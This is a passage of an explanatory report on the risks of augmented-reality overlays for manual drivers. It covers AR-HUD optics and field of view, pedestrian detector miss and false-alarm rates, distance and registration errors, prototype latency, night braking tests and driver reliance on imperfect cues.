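# Risks of augmented-reality overlays in manual driving: imperfect detections and hidden road information

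## What does an overlay add to, or take away from, a driver's view?

Augmented-reality overlays are computer graphics that appear on top of the driver's view of the real road in some cars and prototypes. An overlay might be an arrow lying along a side street, a red line over a lane marking, or a box around a pedestrian. *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces Across Driver Roles* (Vezzani, Strada and Bottino, 2026) traces the idea to aviation, where cockpit displays put images from infrared or visible-light sensors in the pilot's line of sight for flying in poor visibility. Overlays in cars are similarly meant to give drivers useful information while their eyes stay on the road.

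Suppose a driver is going home at dusk along a street with parked cars on both sides. A camera behind the windscreen feeds a detector, software that finds people and vehicles in the picture, and the display draws a bright box around a woman waiting at the kerb. The driver notices her early and eases off the accelerator. Further on, a man in a dark coat steps out between two vans, but the display draws no box around him because the detector has not found him.

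Part of the danger in this scene comes from the missed detection. The driver may have come to expect a box around anyone who matters, and the man, who matters most here, has none. But the overlay could do harm even with a perfect detector, because its graphics also change what the driver sees. A bright box around the woman may hold the driver's attention while the man walks in plain sight, or it may lie across him. A few prototypes can also blur or delete parts of the scene, so a person whom the software mistook for clutter could vanish from view.

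A miss is a real hazard, like the man between the vans, that the detector does not report and the overlay therefore leaves unmarked. A false alarm is a mark where there is no hazard, such as a box around a postbox. Inattentional blindness is looking at something without noticing it because attention is on something else. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) gives the example of a driver reading a text message on the windscreen, whose gaze rests on the brake light of the car in front but who does not notice that it is lit.

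### Where the graphics come from

Overlays in production cars come from a head-up display (HUD), a projector that makes an image appear to float beyond the windscreen. A small unit in the dashboard forms the image, and mirrors and lenses direct its light onto the windscreen. Mihalascu explains in *How Does A Head-Up Display Actually Work?* that the windscreen reflects some of this light towards the driver, who still sees the road through the glass. An augmented-reality HUD (AR-HUD) aligns its graphics with objects on the road.

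An AR-HUD can draw in only a small part of the driver's view. Zhou, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Automotive Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays*, suggest that the image should cover the car's own lane and half a lane on either side, which requires a horizontal field of view of at least 20°. A typical AR-HUD has 10°. At a distance *d*, a display with a field of view θ spans a width of 2*d* tan(θ/2), so 10° covers about 3.5 metres, or one lane, at 20 metres. If the display is centred straight ahead and a pedestrian stands on the pavement five metres to the side of the driver's line of travel, that person is 14° off centre at 20 metres, but the display reaches only 5° to each side. The pedestrian is within the display's field of view only at distances of about 57 metres or more. The display may therefore be unable to draw a box around somebody close to the car, even though the detector has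 found them.

A full windshield display would remove this limit by covering the driver's whole forward view. *GM Develops Augmented Reality Windshield* (MIT Technology Review, 2010) describes a General Motors prototype that used light-emitting coatings to turn the entire windscreen into a transparent display. It highlighted road edges and obstacles, such as a running animal, in fog or darkness. Sixteen years later, Vezzani and colleagues still find that researchers explore such displays mainly in virtual and simulated environments, because the hardware is immature. This affects the evidence on overlays because a simulated windscreen, unlike a real AR-HUD, can put a box anywhere and at any size.

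Headsets and glasses are the remaining way to show an overlay. Their graphics move with the wearer's head, so they can mark things well to the side of the road. *Display in the Air* (2024), a study of navigation through AR glasses, describes this as their main potential advantage over the HUD and notes that the HUD's field of view covers only the lane in front.

### Adding light and replacing the picture

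A HUD, like most AR glasses, is a see-through display. Light from the real scene passes through the glass, and the projector can add light to it but cannot remove any. A projector shows black by emitting no light, so a black shape on the windscreen would be invisible. *The Role of Head-Up Display in Computer-Assisted Instruction* (2010) describes the same limit as a failure of occlusion, in which the real scene shines through where a virtual object should hide it. A HUD therefore cannot erase the man between the vans, but a bright enough graphic in front of him can lower his contrast until he is hard to make out.

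Some research devices are exceptions, though they are worn on the head and are not windscreens. *Artificial Blur Effect for Optical See-through Near-Eye Displays* (2025) cites work on see-through headsets with an extra layer that dims or blocks incoming light at chosen points.

A video headset instead blocks the direct view, films the road with cameras and shows the wearer the processed film on small screens. Software can brighten, recolour, cover or delete any pixel before the wearer sees it. However, the wearer sees the road only as well as the cameras do, with less detail than in a direct view and with some delay. If the headset freezes, the driver can no longer see the current road, whereas a driver whose HUD goes dark can still see it through the windscreen.

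### Add, diminish, modify

MIRAGE shows most clearly what software can do with this freedom. Jansen, Britten and colleagues (*MIRAGE*, 2026) built this open-source research tool for trying out such effects in a moving car. A camera at the front of the car films the road, a detector sorts the picture into categories such as cars, people and traffic lights, and the user wears a video headset that shows the altered film on a virtual windscreen. The tool offers 15 effects, grouped by what they do to the scene.

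Some overlay effects add information to the driver's view, such as an outline around a cyclist or a distance written beside a car. The cyclist remains as visible as before, except for any part the outline covers.

Other effects, known as diminished reality, blur, fade, shrink or remove something real. For example, a system might soften the fronts of buildings so that pedestrians in front of them stand out. Removal is the most extreme form, and it requires the system to fill the gap left by the object. In MIRAGE, a generative model creates a plausible background, which is a guess about what lies behind the object and may be wrong.

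The remaining effects keep the object in the picture but modify how it looks. The software changes its size, position, colour or style, or replaces it with a symbol. Jansen and colleagues give the example of enlarging a pedestrian who is approaching the kerb. This could make the pedestrian easier to notice, but people use apparent size to judge distance, so a driver may think the pedestrian is nearer than they really are.

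A single design can combine these. For example, fading a building at a blind corner to show the pedestrian behind it removes a wall from the driver's view and adds a person. A HUD can't produce most of the effects listed, because it only projects light. It can outline a cyclist or tint a car, but it can't blur a façade or remove a van from view. The risks of adding therefore apply to cars that people can buy, while the risks of removing apply to video headsets and displays that may follow them.

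### Graphics that stay put and graphics that follow the road

Overlays also differ in how they relate to the world outside. A screen-fixed graphic, such as the speed readout, stays in the same place on the display. A conformal graphic lines up with a real object or stretch of road and moves with it in the driver's view. Many cars show both at once. According to Audi's *Augmented reality head-up display*, the Q4 e-tron shows the speed and current traffic signs in a fixed strip that appears about three metres ahead of the driver, while turn arrows and lane warnings appear above it, at roughly ten metres or more, and line up with the road.

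Conformal graphics are much harder to draw because the system has to track the positions of the object, the car and the driver's eyes, all of which change while the computer is still working. Audi says its software takes data from the front camera, radar and satellite navigation and redraws the symbols 60 times a second. Because a fraction of a second passes between sensing an object and drawing its mark, the software predicts how far the car will have moved in the meantime. A last step, a few milliseconds before the picture appears, cancels the shaking from potholes and braking. Any remaining gap between the graphic and its object is called the registration error.

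A speed readout that sits slightly too low still gives the right speed, but a box that is 2° off sits about a metre away from a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, perhaps on bare pavement or on somebody else. Conformal marks such as these boxes also pick out individual pedestrians, which screen-fixed marks, such as a general pedestrian warning symbol, largely don't. A driver who has grown used to the boxes may begin to treat them as a complete list and assume that a pavement without boxes has no people on it.

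### Why manual driving is the hard case

Manual driving means that a person steers, brakes and watches the road, with or without warnings from the car. The standard scale of automation, from the engineering body SAE, runs from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. Vezzani and colleagues call the person at levels 0 to 2 an "active driver", who remains responsible for controlling the car and watching its surroundings. Level 2 is hard to classify because the car can hold its lane and its distance while the person supervises. Jansen and colleagues list it under both manual driving and supervision. Driving a level 2 car with the steering assistant switched on does not meet the definition of manual driving.

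The distinction matters because much of the research on overlays, and especially on removing things from view, concerns passengers. Earlier work by Colley and colleagues, for instance, removed vehicles from the view of a crowded intersection, but for people in fully automated traffic. An overlay only informs these passengers. The car brakes based on its own sensors, so its path stays the same even if a passenger overlooks a cyclist.

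A manual driver relies on sight to find hazards, keep the car in its lane and judge its speed, so anything that disturbs the view can disturb all of these tasks at once. If the driver misses a pedestrian, there may be nothing else to catch the error. Many cars have automatic emergency braking as a safeguard, but if it depends on the same camera and detector as the overlay, it is liable to miss the same people the overlay fails to mark.

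### What is on the road in late 2026

AR-HUDs are on sale in compact cars as well as luxury ones. Volkswagen put one into series production in its compact electric models, the ID.3 and ID.4, and Audi offers one as an option in the Q4 e-tron. The Mercedes S-Class has had floating turn arrows since its 2021 model. S&P Global Mobility forecasts that China will make 84% of the world's AR-HUDs by 2031 (Shu, 2026, *China reshapes cockpit display race, set to produce 84% of global AR-HUDs*).

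These products mark less than the dusk scene suggests. Audi's display lays a red line over a lane marking when the car drifts towards it without a turn signal, puts a coloured stripe on the vehicle ahead while the cruise control is following it, and shows the way at junctions. Audi does not mention pedestrians in its description. It is also uncertain how exactly the graphics in some of these cars follow the road. Vezzani and colleagues judge that fully registered AR-HUDs "remain uncommon in mass-produced vehicles". They left the Volkswagen and Mercedes systems out of their review because neither company had published enough technical detail to assess. Audi has published more, but only as the company's own account of its product.

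Demonstrations often show boxes around people. At the CES technology fair in 2021, Panasonic showed an AR-HUD that detects pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles and informs the driver about them, according to ERTICO's *Panasonic's innovative augmented reality HUD in cars by 2024*.

Wider displays are getting closer to production. On 4 November 2026 the supplier FUTURUS launched a transparent HUD that uses a thin film in the glass to show information across the full width of the windscreen, according to Gasgoo's *FUTURUS launches world's first TPHUD, eliminating windshield bottom black coating* (2026). The same week Mercedes-Benz showed a holographic windscreen with navigation on the driver's side and separate content for the passenger, which the driver cannot see. Zurvas (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz Holographic Display Splits the Windscreen*, reports that it is not ready for series production.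 The optics company ZEISS (2026) and three partners, including Hyundai Mobis, aim to start mass production of a holographic windscreen by 2029. A display that spans the glass does not necessarily show graphics that follow the road, and the uses ZEISS names, speed and navigation, could be entirely screen-fixed.

Passengers have already used augmented-reality glasses on real streets. *Touring Weilheim in Mixed Reality* (Huebel, 2026), written for the company LP-Research, describes a June 2026 demonstration in the Bavarian town of Weilheim, where visitors rode through town wearing glasses that labeled shops and overlaid Roman roads on the landscape. Systems that diminish or modify the view of the road are at an earlier stage. When Jansen and colleagues tested MIRAGE on public roads, the headset wearer sat in the passenger seat while an experimenter drove with an unaltered view, because the prototype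 was not safe enough for a driver to wear.

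## How often do detectors err, and how does an error reach the driver's eyes?

An augmented-reality system takes several steps to draw a box around a pedestrian. A camera photographs the road many times a second, and a detector searches each picture for people and vehicles. Tracking software links the detections from one picture to the next, and another program estimates how far away each object is. The display then calculates where to draw the box so that it surrounds the pedestrian from the driver's viewpoint. Depending on which step fails, the driver sees no box, a box around nothing, a wrong label, a box that flickers, or a box that lags behind its object or sits to one side of it.

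### What the camera records and the detector reports

Software cannot detect a person who does not show up in the camera's picture. Vezzani and colleagues list rain, fog, flare from bright lights and blur from the car's vibrations as weaknesses of ordinary colour cameras. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, gives a precise three-dimensional map but also does much worse in heavy rain or fog. Radar works in any weather but resolves little detail. Thermal cameras record body heat, which helps at night if their pictures line up with the ordinary camera's. Some pairs of pictures are misaligned in one of the two driving datasets used in *Strip-Fusion* (2026), a method for combining thermal and ordinary pictures.

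A detector turns each picture into a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors tend to find the same person several times, so a clean-up step keeps the most confident box and deletes others that largely overlap it. In a crowd, this can delete the box of someone standing close behind another person. The software then discards all boxes that score below a chosen threshold, and the display draws the rest. The display therefore misses a person whose box scores too low, and it shows a false alarm when a litter bin's box scores high enough. If the box is right but the class is wrong, the driver might read "pedestrian" beside a cyclist, who will reach the car's path much sooner than someone on foot.

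A detection can count as correct even if its box fits the person loosely. Researchers usually accept a box if its overlap with the person's true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size can therefore sit a third of its width to one side and still be accepted.

### Where to set the threshold

The number of misses depends greatly on the threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street pictures from 31 European cities. The pictures contained 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall. The table shows the share of these pedestrians that four of the detectors missed at each threshold.

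| Detector | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |

YOLOv12-X is a general-purpose detector, and the others specialise in pedestrians. The best of them missed about one person in 80 at the lowest threshold and one in nine at the highest. But the lowest threshold, zero, would be unusable for an overlay because it accepts every guess, however weak. The table leaves out the false marks this would produce because the study counts only misses.

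Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, measured both missed pedestrians and false detections. Their detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still instructive. They calculated that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery surface needs 22 metres for an emergency stop. For each of 44 detectors, they then found the threshold that missed the fewest clearly visible pedestrians within that distance. Most detectors could find all 348 pedestrians, and seven still missed one. At these thresholds, however, the detectors also produced many "ghost detections", boxes in places that have nothing to do with any pedestrian. Even the lowest rate was 0.48 per picture, or about one in every two pictures. A driver could hardly use a display that showed all of these.

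False marks also outnumber correct ones because hazards are rare. In a hypothetical example, one in 200 roadside objects is a hazard, and the overlay marks 95% of hazards (its recall) and 2% of harmless objects. Out of 10,000 objects, it marks on average 47.5 of the 50 hazards and 199 of the 9,950 harmless objects. Only about 19% of its 246.5 marks are therefore correct, although both error rates look small.

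If a higher threshold cuts the false marks to 0.2% of harmless objects but lowers recall to 80%, about 67% of the marks are right. The display now looks far more trustworthy, but it misses ten of the 50 hazards instead of two or three. On a quiet road where only one object in 2,000 is a hazard, about 2% of the marks would be right at the original settings. The same detector can therefore seem reliable in a busy high street and useless in the country. Which setting is safer depends on how drivers respond to false marks and missed hazards, which a later section covers.

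Benchmarks do not count all of these false alarms. If a detector puts a box around a man sitting outside a café, the benchmark counts it as a correct detection of a person, but the box marks no hazard for the driver. An overlay that marks everyone its detector finds will have lower precision at marking hazards than the detector's own figures suggest, unless another program first predicts who is likely to step into the road.

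### Which people go unmarked

Detectors miss partly hidden people most often. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on KITTI, a standard set of pictures from German roads. The detector missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians and 27% of the largely hidden ones.

The miss rate also depends on which part of the body is hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 for an eye, ear or the nose. A parked car hides the parts that the detectors depend on most and leaves the head and shoulders in view, so the man stepping out between two vans at dusk is a typical example of a pedestrian they miss.

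A pedestrian's pose and orientation have a smaller effect. The same detectors missed people whose legs were straight and close together, usually because they were standing still, about 7 points more often than people in a walking pose. They also missed people seen from the side 3 points more often than people facing the car and 6 points more often than people facing away. Drivers normally see people crossing the road from the side. The gaps remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues excluded everyone less than 110 pixels tall, so small, distant figures do not explain them.

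Distance also affects how many pedestrians a detector misses. Averaged over a range of thresholds, the older detectors that Feifel and colleagues tested missed about 4% to 5% of clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres and 9% to 12% of those further away. An AR-HUD's field of view is so narrow that it includes a pedestrian five metres to the side only when they are at least about 57 metres away, where these detectors perform worse. In the test images, a pedestrian 22 metres away is about 190 pixels tall, so one at 57 metres would be only about 73.

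At night, the errors tend to be misses. *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset from a camera on a mobile robot, includes a manual check of detections in 300 pictures from crowded, uncrowded and night-time scenes. In the dark, recall fell while precision stayed high. If the same holds for car cameras, the driver will see fewer boxes at night, but the boxes that appear will still be accurate, so the driver will get no warning that the system has become worse.

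Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brandao, which found that detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. They also cite *Bias behind the Wheel* (Li and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined age, gender and skin colour and found stronger biases at night. Neither result shows how often the detectors in current cars miss children, but there is reason to expect the gap to persist, because children are small and more easily hidden behind parked cars.

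All of these figures also depend on the detector's training data, and a good score on one set of roads is little evidence of a good score on another. Onyenweaku and colleagues ran a KITTI-trained detector on 350 street pictures from Lagos, and its accuracy score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 0.88 to 0.45. A detector trained on CityPersons, another set of street pictures, scored 0.74 on the same Lagos pictures. The two training sets differ in many ways, including size and camera, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered.

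### From single pictures to whole encounters

Most of these figures count pictures of people, whereas a driver meets each person once, for several seconds. Suppose that 100 pedestrians each stay in view for three seconds and that the camera takes 30 pictures a second. The detector has 9,000 chances to find a person. If it misses 10% of them, it might miss each pedestrian in nine scattered pictures out of 90, and the driver would notice at most some flickering. Or it might miss ten pedestrians for the full three seconds and find the other 90 in every picture. The benchmark score is the same in both cases. Real detectors probably fall somewhere between the two, because a dark coat or a parked van makes a person hard to detect in many consecutive pictures.

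The usual benchmark figure reflects an encounter even less closely. Feifel and colleagues explain that evaluators set the threshold at nine levels, which produce between one false detection per 100 pictures and one per picture, and take the geometric average of the nine miss rates. A car has to run at one threshold, where its miss rate may be well above or below that average. The most common version of the test also leaves out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or less than 65% visible. Detectors published from 2018 to 2022 had average miss rates of 9% to 11% on this test, but 33% to 53% on the people it excludes because too little of them is visible.

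Detectors can also rank differently when only nearby pedestrians are counted. Of the four designs that Feifel and colleagues trained, the one with the worst average on the common test produced the fewest ghost detections in finding the nearby pedestrians. Most of the clearly visible people in the test pictures stood more than 22 metres away, so the test mainly measured how well a detector found people whom the car could still easily avoid.

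Tracking software makes detections steadier by matching each new box with the boxes in earlier pictures and predicting where the object will be next. If the detector loses a pedestrian for a few pictures, the tracker can keep the mark on the display, but it can't mark a person whom the detector never finds. A mark may also linger after its object has gone, or keep moving along a predicted path after the pedestrian has stopped. Trackers can filter out false detections by waiting until an object has appeared in several pictures in a row. At 30 pictures a second, waiting for three pictures delays the mark on a real pedestrian by up to a tenth of a second.

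### Braking tests on a track

Tests of automatic emergency braking come closer to counting encounters, because each run has one pedestrian and one outcome. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring club AAA, tested four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years at 25 mph (40 km/h) with an adult dummy crossing the road. At night, these cars avoided 60% of collisions, while those in AAA's 2019 tests avoided none. With the dummy in high-visibility clothing, the cars avoided 95% of collisions by day, but at night the results ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The tests were on straight, dry asphalt, so they do not measure the effect of rain.

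Clothing had an even larger effect in a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at a crossing dummy in the dark, again at 40 km/h, and varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, but the Subaru Forester in only 2%.

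IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports the results by condition. The next table shows how much speed each car lost on average before reaching the dummy, with its low beams on. The first figure in each cell is for an unlit crossing, and the second is for one with the federally recommended lighting.

| Dummy's clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
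|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% / 39% | 30% / 84% | 100% / 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% / 0% | 53% / 62% | 100% / 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| White | 0% / 62% | 38% / 32% | 100% / 100% |

The strips ran along the limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may instead have registered separate pieces. A driver would probably have seen this dummy without help. The dummy in black on an unlit road is more worrying, because the human eye and the Honda's sensors both fail there. An overlay with the same weakness would not mark the person the driver most needs help seeing.

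Newer cars do better on the standard test. In March, IIHS (2026) listed 45 models that had earned its highest award, which now requires a good rating for pedestrian braking as standard equipment. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) added the 2026 Mazda CX-5 in July. But IIHS said in 2025 that the dummies in the standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so the test does not measure whether a car still ignores reflective strips.

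Braking tests are indirect evidence about overlays because a car should brake hard only when it is nearly certain of a collision, while a display can draw a box earlier and on weaker evidence. Some of the cars that failed to brake may therefore have detected the dummy, but with too little confidence to act. The tests are better evidence about automatic braking as a backup to the overlay. IIHS found earlier that pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make a negligible difference on dark roads, where a driver who has overlooked a pedestrian most needs them.

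### How far away is the person?

After detecting a pedestrian, the system must estimate how far away they are. It can do this with a single camera in two ways, and Onyenweaku and colleagues show how each produces errors.

The simpler way uses the person's height in the picture. If a camera has a focal length of *f* pixels and the box is *h* pixels tall, a person of height *S* is at a distance of *fS*/*h*. The program has to assume a value for *S*. Onyenweaku and colleagues use 1.83 metres for the KITTI pictures, so a child 1.2 metres tall who is 20 metres away would be placed at about 30 metres.

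The other way uses a neural network that estimates the distance of every point in the picture. Onyenweaku and colleagues use the distance to the nearest surface inside the pedestrian's box, but when a parked car covers the person's legs, that surface is the car. For one partly hidden pedestrian, this method gave 13.6 metres and the height method gave 20.8 metres. The height method still works in such cases if the box spans the whole body. For a fully visible pedestrian in the same picture, the two methods agreed to within 20 centimetres.

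Given one heavily hidden and one fully visible pedestrian, a score based on the disagreement between the two estimates identifies the hidden one about 91% of the time, without extra training. The score works only for people the detector has found, so it can't help with the 27% of largely hidden pedestrians that the detector missed.

If the display writes the distance beside the box, the driver sees any error in that number. A wrong distance can also make a box vanish if the system draws boxes only within a certain range. It also shifts the box slightly, because the camera and the driver see the road from different places. If the camera is 40 centimetres to one side of the driver's eyes and the system places a pedestrian at 13.6 metres instead of the true 20.8, the box shifts by about 20 centimetres at the pedestrian's actual distance.

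### Putting the mark in the right place

For the last step, the software needs data on the position of the driver's eyes, the car's motion and how the windscreen bends light. Vezzani and colleagues report that some systems track the eyes with a camera, while many rely on a fixed factory calibration or manual adjustment. Three calculations show how large the registration error can be if the software does not correct for movement.

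The first concerns a turning car. If the system draws the mark 150 milliseconds after the camera takes the picture, a car turning at 20° a second, enough to round a right-angled corner in 4.5 seconds, turns 3° during the delay. Without a correction, the mark is 3° out, which is about one metre for an object 20 metres away.

The same delay matters much less if the car is driving straight and the pedestrian is walking across at 1.5 metres a second. The pedestrian moves about 0.2 metres during the delay, so the box trails slightly but still touches them. The car's rotation is the greater problem, but it is easier to correct because motion sensors in the car measure it directly, whereas a pedestrian may stop or change direction at any moment.

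Head movement causes the third kind of shift. A HUD's image appears to float at a fixed distance *v*, closer than the real object at distance *D*. If the driver's head moves sideways by *m* and the display does not correct for it, the mark slides across the object by *m*(*D*/*v* − 1). For a 5-centimetre movement, an image at 3 metres and an object at 50 metres, the shift is about 0.8 metres. Moving the image out to 10 metres reduces it to 0.2 metres. Zhou and colleagues recommend an image distance of more than 10 metres, and a smaller shift is one benefit of this, but they report that common mirror-based designs typically place the image at less than 8 metres.

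A head movement can also make the image disappear. The driver sees it only from within a small region, the eyebox, which is usually at least 9 centimetres wide, according to Zhou and colleagues. Human eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart, so with a 9-centimetre eyebox, moving the head 5 centimetres sideways leaves one eye unable to see the image.

A box around a pedestrian needs only the pedestrian's position relative to the car, which the camera supplies, but a label on a restaurant or an arrow based purely on a map also needs the car's position in the world. Vezzani and colleagues note that satellite positioning becomes unreliable between tall buildings and in tunnels. Schramm, Otto and colleagues (2025), in *Blending the Worlds*, ran into the positioning problem when they showed place labels to 38 passengers in a moving car. They point out that a moving vehicle's position and orientation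 are much harder to estimate than those of somebody standing or walking. They left out shadows beneath the labels, which normally help people judge distance, partly because a misplaced shadow could mislead passengers.

A displaced box may be worse for a driver than no box, since it draws the eye to the wrong spot. Vezzani and colleagues warn that a mark at the wrong depth can cause errors in spatial judgement even if it lies in the right direction, and that rapid switching between depths can make the display look unstable. We can't tell from either effect how many centimetres of error a driver can tolerate while steering and braking. The limit probably depends on the scene. An error of half a metre is harmless beside a lone pedestrian on an empty pavement, but in a group it can put the box around the wrong person.

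### Delays and faults in a working prototype

MIRAGE, the research tool for changing a passenger's view of the road, runs most of this chain in a single program, and Jansen and colleagues measured how long its parts take. The program first shrinks each picture to fit within 640 by 640 pixels. A small, fast detector from the YOLO family outlines the objects, a second network estimates distances, and a third fills the gaps left by removed objects. The program then draws the effects and enlarges the result to the original size. Shrinking the picture saves time but removes detail, and distant pedestrians show little detail to begin with.

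For the benchmark, Jansen and colleagues ran each of seven videos three times with all the networks and effects switched on, the most demanding case. The table shows the average times on five Nvidia graphics cards.

| Graphics card | Outlining objects | Filling gaps | Estimating distance | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 134 ms | 147 ms | 148 ms | 21 |
| RTX 4070 Ti Super | 76 ms | 85 ms | 85 ms | 28 |
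| RTX 4080 Super | 89 ms | 105 ms | 107 ms | 29 |
| RTX 4090 | 72 ms | 86 ms | 87 ms | 28 |
| RTX 5080 | 58 ms | 72 ms | 72 ms | 39 |

Drawing the effects took about a tenth of a millisecond or less. The three networks run side by side, so the delay is closer to the time of the slowest one than to the sum of all three. On the RTX 3080, the delay is almost equal to the 150 milliseconds in the turning example. On the RTX 5080, the same turn would displace a mark by about half a metre at 20 metres. The full delay is longer, because these times do not include the camera or the headset. They are also averages from which Jansen and colleagues removed extreme outliers. This is sensible for comparing graphics cards, but it leaves out the rare long delays that are most likely to put a mark on the wrong person on the road.

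Whether such delays are acceptable depends on the standard. According to work by Neumeier and colleagues, cited by Jansen and colleagues, driving performance begins to suffer at a delay of 300 milliseconds, and MIRAGE can stay below that. Jansen and colleagues also cite Mania and colleagues, who found that delays of more than 15 to 20 milliseconds already degrade performance and the sense of immersion. All five cards produce much longer delays than that. A video headset can delay its footage until the marks are ready, so that each mark fits its object, but the driver then sees the whole road late. A HUD cannot delay the driver's view of the road, so any delay that the software fails to predict leaves a gap between mark and object.

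Running the networks side by side also creates a timing error. The distance network is the slowest, so in the benchmark the program spread its computation over ten update cycles. A finished picture may therefore combine an outline from one moment with a distance from an earlier one. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so the distance shown beside a mark can be out of date even if the network estimated it correctly.

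Jansen and colleagues also note that the detector may assign the wrong class, the distances may be inaccurate, and the gap-filling network may add nonexistent objects or cover a real cyclist. MIRAGE does not track objects between frames, so its effects can become inconsistent when an object reappears or changes position. It also builds no three-dimensional model of the scene, and its camera films the road from a different point than the wearer's eyes. The resulting offset is especially noticeable when the graphics lie over the headset's direct view of the road rather than over the front camera's video. Of the nine experts who tried the prototype on the road, two were pleasantly surprised by how well it outlined objects, five pointed out wrong detections, and three complained about the delay and the low frame rate.

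## What do drivers do when a hazard is unmarked or a mark is false?

A pedestrian the detector misses is often still visible through the windscreen. The miss leads to a collision only if the driver also overlooks the pedestrian. A false alarm does harm only if the driver reacts to it, or looks at it while something else is happening. The danger from detector errors therefore depends on what drivers have come to expect from the marks.

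### Reliance and compliance

Reliance means treating an unmarked scene as safe. A driver who relies on the overlay searches a pavement less carefully when it has no boxes, and so may miss the same hazard the detector missed. Compliance means acting on a mark by looking towards it, slowing down or braking. A driver who complies with a false alarm may brake for a postbox and surprise the driver behind. After enough false alarms, the driver may stop believing the marks and respond late to a correct one, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

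Both habits make sense on average. In the earlier example of a street where one roadside object in 200 is a hazard and about one mark in five is correct, only one unmarked object in 3,900 is a hazard. A driver who pays less attention to unmarked objects there will be right almost every time. If a higher threshold makes two marks in three correct, about one unmarked object in 1,000 is a hazard, roughly four times the earlier rate. The driver then has more reason to believe the marks but less reason to trust an unmarked pavement, and can easily confuse the two.

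Better detectors may also make drivers rely more on the overlay. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without properly examining the evidence. They report that people can become more likely to overlook a machine's failures as the machine becomes more reliable, though they also cite a contrary result. For example, if an overlay leaves 20 hazards in 100 unmarked and the driver keeps searching the road, the driver might overlook 10% of those 20, or two hazards. If a better overlay leaves only five unmarked, but the driver has largely stopped searching and overlooks 40% of them, the driver still misses two.

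### Cues and the targets they leave out

Military researchers studied this problem about two decades before AR-HUDs appeared in ordinary cars. Their work was on cues, which are graphics that direct a searcher to a target. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people searched pictures of hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines. The pictures surrounded them in a virtual-reality room, and special glasses added graphics like those of a helmet display. An arrow pointed to half of the targets and turned into an aiming mark once the target was in view. Some scenes contained a nuclear device, which participants were told to report first.

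The arrows helped people find the targets they expected, but also drew their attention away from the nuclear device. People detected expected targets more often regardless of priority, even though they knew the device mattered most. A pedestrian the detector misses is in much the same position as the device, but drivers know that people step into the road, so an unmarked pedestrian should surprise them less than a nuclear device would.

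It is unclear whether conformal graphics make this problem better or worse. Yeh and Seagull's participants found the unexpected device more often when the cues lined up with the terrain than when they stayed in a fixed place on the display. Warden and colleagues, however, cite a meta-analysis of aircraft HUDs in which conformal graphics helped pilots overall but made them worse at detecting outside events that the HUD did not show. They also cite an experiment in which soldiers used a cue that was right 85% of the time. An arrow in a headset helped them more than a handheld display when the cue was right, but also misled them more when the cue pointed to a non-target.

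Warden and colleagues then tested the same trade-off indoors. They showed each of 56 people an object and asked them to find it among 48 around a room. In some trials participants had no help, and in others a headset showed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with its location, or a picture of it. The cues were always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture, but the most effective cue was also the one people most often followed when it was wrong.

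A good cue is tempting because it saves search time. In a simple model of search, a person without a cue inspects on average half of the objects before reaching the target. This takes *a* + *nT*/2 seconds, where *n* is the number of other objects, *T* is the time to inspect each one, and *a* is the time to confirm the target and respond. A perfect arrow cuts the time to *a* + *T*. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, a cue that was always right halved the search time from 10 seconds to 5, with *a* at about 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.33. Almost all the remaining time was spent confirming and responding. A person who trusts the arrow can save still more time by confirming the target less carefully, but confirming is the step that reveals a wrong cue.

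Warden's participants could stop searching once they had found the object, but a driver who has found the marked pedestrian still has to look for others.

There is some evidence that people rely less on cues after seeing them fail. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people noticed an unexpected target appearing together with a cued one more often when the cues were only partly reliable. An overlay that occasionally makes an obvious mistake might therefore keep drivers more alert than one that seems perfect.

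### Are false alarms worse than misses?

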